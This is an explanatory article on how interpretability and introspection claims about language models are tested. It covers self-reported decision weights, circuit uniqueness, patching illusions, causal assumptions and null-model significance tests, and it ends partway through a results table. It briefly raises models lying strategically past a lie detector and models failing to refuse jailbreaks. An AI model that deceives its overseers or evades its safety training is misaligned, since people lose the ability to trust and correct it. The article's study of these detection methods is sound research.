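The reply works only if the test includes the cases where the explanation would fail. Such cases are easy to miss, as the electricity forecasts show. If one week in twenty had corrupted data, readers would correctly judge whether a forecast was reliable 0.95 × 95.0 + 0.05 × 30.0 = 91.8% of the time without the text and 0.95 × 98.3 + 0.05 × 15.0 = 94.1% of the time with it. The text would seem to help, although readers would overlook 85% of the bad forecasts instead of 70%. A reader who called every forecast reliable would be right even more often, 95% of the time.

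Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own programme. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. They recommend constantly looking for ways the task could differ from the real goal. This helps with failures that someone can imagine, but it cannot rule out that several incompatible explanations would pass the same tasks. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and quantifying the remaining uncertainty.

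## Can a model report the weights it decides by?

Most tests of self-explanations can't compare them with the model's real reasons, because nobody knows those reasons in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to choose according to decision weights they picked, then asking it to report those weights. A regression on the model's choices shows which weights it actually learned to use, and researchers can compare its report with the coefficients.

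The method predates language models. In a tradition that Egon Brunswik began in the 1950s, psychologists describe a judgement as a weighted sum of observable cues and estimate the weights from many judgements (Weller and Barkett, *Whose Alignment?*, 2026). One such study compared official guidelines for treating depression with the weights inferred from individual doctors' prescriptions.

### How a regression provides the answer key

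Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each shop for one kind of thing. Macbeth chooses between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ on the same five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100. The character picks the option x with the higher utility,

U(x) = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

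where the fraction puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for size, −60 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light. Compared with condo B, condo A is larger by half the range of sizes, has higher ceilings by a quarter of the range of heights, and has less natural light by half the range of light. If the other two attributes are equal, A's utility exceeds B's by 80 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.25 − 40 × 0.5 = 5, so Macbeth chooses A.

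The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character, without ever showing them the weights. Common sense is no help here, since Macbeth is as likely to want a small, dark condo as a large, bright one. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression,

log[ P(A) / P(B) ] = β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅,

where dᵢ is the difference between A and B on attribute i, as a share of its range. If the model has learned Macbeth's rule, the coefficient for size will be about twice the one for light, and the one for ceiling height will be negative. These coefficients are the model's decision weights and serve as the answer key.

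Choices reveal only the proportions between weights, because multiplying all of Macbeth's weights by ten would not change his choices. Plunkett and colleagues therefore compare weights by correlation, which does not change if a model overstates every weight by the same factor.

Finally, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and state how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without saying which option they preferred. Each request came in a fresh conversation, so the models could not infer the weights from their earlier answers. The researchers averaged ten reports per character.

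### Three experiments

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and decision weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and decision weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no trained weights, before report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
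| New characters with no trained weights, after report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first three rows come from the first experiment. Training on choices alone made the models' reports moderately accurate, with 95% intervals of 0.47 to 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.42 to 0.59 for the smaller model. The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, could not predict them.

These correlations probably understate how accurate the reports are, because the estimated weights used to check them also contain errors. Each set of five weights is estimated from only 50 choices. If the estimates correlate at 0.9 with the weights the model really uses, even a perfect report would correlate with the estimates at only 0.9.

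In the second experiment, the researchers showed the models correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose by about 0.2. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people is about 0.80.

The third experiment used 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, so the models chose by their own ideas of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on reports also helped here, which suggests that it teaches something more general than recalling the trained weights. But common sense can produce both the choices and the reports, so a model could score well by stating what most people would expect Valjean to want. Part of the gain may come from learning to express such expectations as numbers. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would show how much of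 the 0.71 requires self-knowledge.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. They also note that an outsider can find the weights by sampling the model's choices and fitting a regression, as the researchers did. This method can therefore check a self-report only when the regression works, and in those cases the self-report isn't needed.

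### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) gives the example of someone who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and says that she judges risks by how easily examples come to mind. Her report may be accurate, but she bases it only on knowing that people generally do this. A grounded report, in contrast, depends causally on the state or process it describes.

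Fine-tuning can make a model's reports match its decision weights in two ways. It may change the decision weights, which then shape the report, or it may change them and separately teach the model a matching description. The second case is confounding, with training as the common cause. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish the two.

The difference matters when the model's behaviour changes. If further training made the model ignore ceiling height when it chooses for Macbeth, a grounded report would no longer include the −60, but a stored description might.

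Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking by adding a single learned vector to its activations, and the model also became aware of this tendency. Lindsey infers that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. However, the vector could also push the model towards risky choices and towards the word "risky" through separate mechanisms.

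Morris and Plunkett thought that another of Lindsey's experiments avoided the problem. He added a vector for a concept such as capital letters and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. The vector is unrelated to the idea of injection, so it should not by itself produce a "yes". But Singh and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on four open-weight models, which often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

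### When and where accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment on open-weight models, which let them look for grounding inside the network. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters. As before, they trained only on choices.

Qwen3-32B learned to choose well before it learned to report its decision weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its decision weights correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its decision weights. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but did not learn to report accurately. The reports of the 4B and 8B models correlated negatively with their choices, and nobody has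 explained why.

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's changes from more and more of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers to find where its two versions store the preferences. The later version lost its learned preferences when they removed changes five or six layers earlier than in the other version. They suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can only use preferences that appear in early enough layers.

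A second experiment tested this idea by restricting which layers could learn the preferences. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and its reports are inaccurate when all of them are trained. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more accurate. When they froze early layers and trained only later ones, the correlation was around zero or negative. The improvement therefore depends on which layers are trained, not just on training fewer parameters.

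### Comparing the parts used for deciding and for reporting

If a report is grounded, the same parts of the network should matter for deciding and for reporting. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues froze the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B and used a second, smaller adapter to teach each version one new character. In each of the 32 pairs they kept, both models chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.

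They used a gradient-based approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the decisions and, separately, to the reports. The cosine similarity between a model's two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Deciding also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

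They confirmed this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and then running the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe, but the test can't yet establish this for an individual model. Scores vary widely, and if they follow a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but ungrounded.

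The comparison also has a weakness that the interval doesn't reflect. All 32 accurate reporters share one version of the model and all 32 inaccurate ones share another, so any other difference between the two versions could contribute to the gap. Comparing characters within the early version avoids this problem, but there similarity correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.38).

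A report that shares a cause with the choice may also fall short of what people expect from introspection. The model could use a stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", both to choose and to report. Changing that fact would change both the choice and the report, so the report would be grounded in this sense. But it would miss any later influence on the choice, such as a tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

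### LAMP: letting the model name the factors

Plunkett and colleagues give the model a list of five attributes. In most real tasks there is no such list, and the model has to say for itself what mattered. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, build a regression from the model's own list. The name stands for Local Attribution Mapping Probe, and for a film review the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model for the probability that the review is positive, along with its reasons. Repeat this ten times and have the model condense the reasons into five factors, such as the acting or the plot.
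2. Ask how important each factor is, from which we get the weights w₁ to w₅.
3. Change each weight slightly at random, send the review back with the altered weights, and ask for a new probability. Do this 50 times.
4. Fit a linear regression of the probabilities on the altered weights.

LAMP's coefficients are easy to misread as weights. In Macbeth's utility formula, each weight multiplies the value of an attribute. Plunkett and colleagues vary the values, so their regression recovers the weights. LAMP keeps the text fixed and varies the weights, so its regression recovers the values if the model simply adds up weighted factors. A negative coefficient for the plot would then mean that the model assigned the plot a negative value, however much weight it originally gave the plot.

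The method also works only if the model adopts the weights it is given, and models don't always do so. Weller and Barkett told five models how heavily a bank had weighted the facts about loan applicants. The weights fitted to the models' decisions remained very different from the bank's, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.21. In a similar experiment with court decisions, however, the instruction raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity from −0.21 to about 0.70.

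Across four models and three datasets, LAMP's regressions explain between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to texts about which the model is nearly certain, because changing the weights hardly changes its answer on them. A test for nonlinearity found none in 466 of 529 regressions, but this is weak support for linearity because such a test can easily miss a curve in 50 noisy answers.

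They also had a model rewrite the texts to reflect altered weights and checked whether the regressions predicted the new probabilities. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for always guessing 0.5. They didn't compare the regressions with predicting that each probability stays the same as for the original text, which would be a harder baseline to beat.

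LAMP tests whether a model responds consistently to its own list of reasons. A model could do so even if it made up the list after deciding, and Chen and colleagues say they are not testing whether the reasons are causally correct.

### Choices outside the training experiments

Some untrained decisions are also close to linear. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a linear regression explained 90% of the variation in Gemini 2.0's scores for randomly generated candidates. Where decisions are not linear, the regression coefficients used to check a model's report can be wrong. For the model that adds 10 points only when a letter is polite and comes from a degree holder, the regression gave 5 points to each property. A correct description of the rule would not match those coefficients, and a form with one number per attribute could not record it.

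Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. To find what drove a particular choice, they multiplied each attribute's coefficient by the difference between the two options on that attribute, since even a heavily weighted attribute is irrelevant if the options are equal on it. The language model named the attribute with the largest product in favour of the predicted option in 61.0% of cases.

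Some of the mismatches are close calls. The model and the regression disagreed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes were closest, but in only 11% in the most clear-cut quarter. To see which was right, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore the better guide where the two disagreed, though far from perfect.

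In these experiments the models still chose from a short list of attributes. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had 12 models recommend one of five hotels and give their reasons. They randomised the hotels' features and their order in the list, so the measured effects are causal. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. The importance of each feature in the models' stated reasons agreed fairly well with its measured effect, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But the models mentioned brands more often than their small effect justified, and did not mention the order of the list, although first place was worth about as much as a price cut of $12 a night. A questionnaire in the style of Plunkett and colleagues, or a regression, would miss this effect if it covered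 only the hotels' features.

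## Does passing a test show that an explanation is the right one?

Suppose application letters score higher when the writer has a degree. If all the polite letters come from degree holders and all the rude ones from people without degrees, a rule based on politeness predicts the scores as well as the true rule does. So economists don't accept a good fit as proof of a cause. They ask which assumptions would rule out other explanations of the same data, and whether those assumptions are believable.

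Interpretability researchers have better tests than goodness of fit, because they can change a network's activations and watch the output. But several explanations can pass these tests too.

### Test scores and the assumptions behind them

Lin and Liu's May 2026 position paper argues that "validation is not identification." A test score shows what changed when someone intervened on the network. Concluding that a particular mechanism caused the behaviour also requires assumptions that rule out other mechanisms with the same score. The table adapts their list. Its last row concerns probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect a concept in the activations and then delete the neurons the classifier relies on.

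| Method | Usual test | Assumption left open | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes after a patch | The patch acts only through the pathway under study | It may act through a parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | Behaviour changes when a feature is turned up | The features are the network's basic units | A feature can matter without being a basic unit |
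| Causal abstraction | Network and algorithm agree after swaps | The search found a real correspondence | A flexible search can produce the agreement itself |
| Probing with deletion | Behaviour changes after the deletion | The concept sits in one place, and the deletion removes all of it | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread out, not absent |

They don't want interpretability researchers to adopt any particular econometric method. In their view, econometrics never ended its disputes about identification, but it did make a habit of conducting them over stated assumptions. They want the same habit for papers on language models, in the form of five rules for anyone who makes a causal claim:

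1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. Name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

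For the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, the listed assumptions would be that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

### How often do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed assumptions in part. Five used a test score to support a causal claim without separately stating what would justify doing so, and three did this in part. The two that didn't do this were both critiques of existing methods. The sample was chosen deliberately and one person did all the coding, so the counts don't show how common the practice is.

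A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders. Cohen's κ is 0 if coders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

| What the coders judged | Same answer | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Tests that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| A test score in place of an assumption | 77% | 0.43 |

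Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers replace an assumption with a test score, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. Lin and Liu argue that the weak agreement on disclosure supports their case, because clear statements would have been easy to code. But a vague coding rule would also produce weak agreement, and the coders mainly disagreed about whether informal remarks on a paper's limitations count as partial disclosure.

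The main result is that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions. The evidence for this is the first audit, which included searches of the main text. The coders could not have checked it, because they had only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue.

The coding also gives little credit to tests that aren't described in econometric terms. It lists "Interpretability in the Wild" as having no test that could refute its claim, but the paper includes a completeness test, and the circuit failed the hardest version of that test.

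Joshi and colleagues ran a similar pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording of about half could suggest a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the unsettled terminology of a young field, not to unreliable findings.

### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. They apply the levels to refusals and to a model's failure to refuse a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

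| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | One can predict refusals from this layer | This layer computes refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change the refusal rate? | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
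| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change would have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The change works for other prompts |

Evidence for an explanation at one level doesn't establish claims at the next. For instance, an average effect across prompts doesn't show what happened on any particular prompt. If a change to the activations raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, the model may still have switched from refusing to complying on some prompts.

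An analyst with a network can go further by running each prompt with and without the change. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for an exactly specified change to the activations, at least if the software's random choices stay fixed, but it is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous, the analyst must know which activations represent that recognition and which others to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching gives the right counterfactual answer as an open problem.

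They also distinguish three claims that researchers often conflate when they call a set of components "the mechanism". The first is that changing the components is sufficient to change the behaviour, which a patch can show. The second is that the components are necessary, so that for a given prompt the behaviour would have been different without them. The third is that no other set would do.

### Explanation as a statistical task

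*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general definition that covers most of these cases. An explanation is anything simpler than the network that answers questions about it. To set up the task, a researcher has to choose three things:

- μ, the questions and how much weight each gets, such as "What is the output for this prompt?" or "What would it be if this activation were zero?";
- 𝓔, the allowed explanations, such as all linear regressions or all circuits;
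- D, the measure of how wrong an answer is.

The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D( q(network), S_e(q) ) ],

where q(network) is the true answer to question q and S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives. The best explanation is the one in 𝓔 with the smallest L. The task is identified if there is only one such explanation, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If there are several, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their software happened to find.

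Several familiar scores are special cases. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are equally weighted swaps and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Even the smallest L may be large, in which case no allowed explanation is good. This is a separate problem from having too many good explanations.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why there may be too many explanations. In *underspecification*, the evidence fits many explanations, as when tone and degree always go together in the letters. This mainly affects methods that predict outputs or concepts without intervening. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects causal methods.

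The paper recommends restricting the allowed explanations in the first case and asking richer questions in the second. The first remedy has limits. In the example of the letters, a rule that rewards degrees is as simple as one that rewards politeness, so a preference for short rules cannot choose between them. To tell them apart, the analyst needs a polite letter from someone without a degree. Asking fewer questions doesn't help, because an explanation that answers every question correctly will still do so when there are fewer, and other explanations may do so too.

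### Two components that are each sufficient

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes the smallest case of overdetermination, restated here in terms of refusals. Suppose components A and B both switch on exactly when a request is dangerous, and the model refuses if at least one is on.

A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same. The circuit "A alone" passes, since A still switches on for every dangerous request. "B alone" and "A and B" also pass. Testing more requests won't distinguish the three circuits, because they all give the right answer to every possible request.

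Preferring the smallest circuit does not help either, because it leaves A and B tied. No rule that treats the two alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

The analyst therefore has to intervene on the components. In the table, "same" means the circuit behaves like the whole model. Interventions on components outside the circuit have no effect on it, because those components stay off.

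| Intervention | Whole model | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses dangerous requests | Same | Same | Same |
| Switch A off | Refuses dangerous requests | Never refuses | Same | Same |
| Switch A on | Refuses everything | Same | Refuses only dangerous requests | Same |
| Switch both off | Never refuses | Same | Same | Same |
| Switch both on | Refuses everything | Same | Same | Same |

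Switching A off rules out "A alone", and switching A on rules out "B alone". Only the circuit with both components fits both results. The two most drastic interventions, which change A and B together, do not distinguish between the candidate circuits. An analyst who switched off both and saw the refusals disappear might take this as strong support for whichever circuit she already believed in.

This works because we knew where to intervene. In a language model, the second pathway may be active only in some contexts, or only after the first has failed, as GPT-2's backup name mover heads are. Nobody has a general method for finding the interventions that would distinguish all the candidate explanations.

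### Patches that create what they seem to find

An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction within an activation instead of the whole activation.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. In between, it computes three numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The signal therefore passes through the third number. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

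The inputs 1 and 5 give (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose an analyst patches the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, so that their sum rises from 1 to 5 in the first run. The patch adds 2 to each of them and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the analyst had patched the third number. Judged by its effect on behaviour, this direction carries the signal, but it contributes nothing to the output in a normal run. The patch works by using variation in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which does not normally vary.

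They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search in two places at layer 8, each time looking for a single direction that carries the position of the names. One place was the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. It isn't part of the known circuit. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its result. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. When the reduction is above 100%, the preference tends to reverse.

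| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations in that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the output by itself, yet removing it eliminates most of the effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction passes both checks, so the method can find real structure. In experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues also found directions that could change a model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Rome", but these failed the same checks.

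In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about the geometry of distributed representations, which interpretability methods ought to discover. They also argue that the check rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that the third number in the copying network carries the signal, but when Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

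This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because the remaining direction is shorter than length one, the length Makelov and colleagues require for patches. After rescaling, the output is 5 again. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after removal and rescaling, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the three numbers can exchange the roles of the directions, so the argument has to rest on the evidence from GPT-2.

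Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 result, which is that the MLP patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report rates of about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if the patch rarely reverses that preference.

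The objection makes the MLP direction a weak finding, but an analyst who had looked only at the 46.7% would still have attributed the signal to a layer that doesn't transmit it when the whole layer is replaced. She could still argue that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but find it implausible, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

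### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations pass the tests in networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by combining "at least one input is 1" with "not both inputs are 1", or by combining "first but not second" with "second but not first".

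They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they found about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms had matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. A search of the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid circuits.

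In these counts, the same algorithm in different neurons is a different explanation, so the number of distinct algorithms is smaller. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that these are toy networks, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in language models should show why.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The components' contributions add up, and the number of possible subsets grows so fast with the size of the network that some different subsets must have nearly the same sum. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, these small differences don't change the answer. The proof doesn't establish how often researchers will encounter such circuits.

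Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, using two-step questions such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. In 28 of 32 questions, giving the neurons the values they take for the first step alone made the model prefer the answer to that step ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to switch the preference. This shows that different neurons can change an answer, but not that different neurons produce it.

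Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual tests for the wrong reason. On questions about capitals, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed nothing, because the neurons were almost equally active for every question. The model needs these neurons to answer, but there is no sign that they contain information about any particular capital.

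Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret multiple circuits in the opposite way in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their task, a model sees a sequence of tokens, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They ran a standard search algorithm on five models with common, rare and mixed tokens and found 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and seemed specialised. But connections found only for one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

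Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. To check their tests, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and the tests detected the difference. Their result concerns narrow tasks, mainly copying, but it shows that there may be no unique set of connections to identify, even when there is a single correct account of the computation.

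A single faithful circuit can also cover more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, and existing methods returned one faithful circuit for both. The number of circuits found is therefore not a reliable guide to the number of mechanisms.

### Does uniqueness matter?

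Many interpretability researchers see their work as engineering. Nanda and colleagues' proxy tasks reflect this view, under which 85 circuits are no problem if each lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues accept that an engineer may not need a unique explanation. Lin and Liu would not apply their rules to engineers who avoid causal language.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. In the refusal example, "A alone" is good enough for someone who only wants to predict refusals on ordinary requests. But a developer shouldn't rely on it to decide which component to protect, because the model's refusals don't depend on A alone. So engineers can do without a unique explanation only if the remaining candidates have the same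 implications for everything the engineers plan to do.

Others think formal disclosure is premature, or fear that sections on assumptions will become boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer that they impose no particular framework and ask researchers to state only the assumptions their interventions already require. They want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory lists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

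Borrowing the rules from economics raises a further difficulty. An economist may have good reason to believe that enrolment in a training programme was effectively random among similar workers, but an analyst of a language model already has good reason to doubt that a patch affects only one pathway, because redundancy is so common in networks. Listing that assumption doesn't make it more credible, so the fourth rule, which calls for a test of the assumption or at least an account of what would refute it, is probably more useful than the third.

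A third group would use simplicity to choose between explanations. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, and some philosophers regard simplicity as evidence of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want to compare explanations by both accuracy and simplicity, although they admit that the field has no settled way to measure simplicity. This rule would remove circuits with superfluous parts. But Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In the refusal example, choosing the simpler circuit would be a mistake, because it would mean discarding "A and B", the only circuit consistent with the intervention results.

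Finally, realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever our tests can establish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute this, but points out that a realist who wants to find the algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Makou and colleagues' result gives realists some encouragement, since what looked like many mechanisms turned out to be one. Méloux and colleagues mention a less encouraging precedent from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different underlying entities, yet they make the same predictions for every experiment. Some descriptions of a network may be equivalent in this way, but "A alone" and "B alone" are not, since switching one component on or off is enough to tell them apart.

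## Do confidence intervals and significance tests carry over?

A labour economist needs a standard error because she has data on some workers and wants to know about all of them. An analyst studying an open-weight model can still need one for the same reason, even though she knows every parameter and the same prompt with the same patch gives the same activations each time. Few claims about models concern a single prompt. The claim "These heads complete the sentence with the right name" covers thousands of possible sentences, of which the analyst has tried perhaps a few hundred.

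Two careful studies of the same behaviour can therefore disagree for several reasons:

- **Prompts.** Another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different result. This is ordinary sampling error.
- **Interventions.** An analyst who patches activations also has to pick the texts that supply the new values, and often the components to replace.
- **Random seeds.** The training seed doesn't matter for a claim about one particular model, but for a claim about how such models work in general, one network is a sample of one. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in the seed. Networks with similar accuracy used one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task.
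- **The analyst's choices.** Methods, scores and cutoffs differ between studies. More prompts don't remove these differences, because each choice can change the quantity that the study estimates.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon that apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

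*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment with a version of BERT that has random parameters and so has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activation patterns still correlate significantly, at the 5% level, with whether the review is positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicts the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests, but the probe's success is less likely to be due to chance. A random network transforms its input without removing all the information in it, so its activations still depend on whether the text contains the word "terrible". An above-chance probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to represent sentiment.

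A better comparison uses null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism in question. The analyst runs the whole method on the trained network and on B networks with random parameters, and records a score for each, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks. Twenty random networks are enough for the 5% level, since 1/21 is 0.048, but only if the trained network beats all of them. If one does at least as well, p is 2/21, or 0.095. According to the paper, no dead salmon can remain after this test when the null models are fully random. That is slightly too strong, because about one random network in twenty would still pass at the 5% level.

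The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Z is the distance from the baseline's average score, measured in standard deviations.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review (BERT) | Every layer is better, with large effects | No layer is significantly better |
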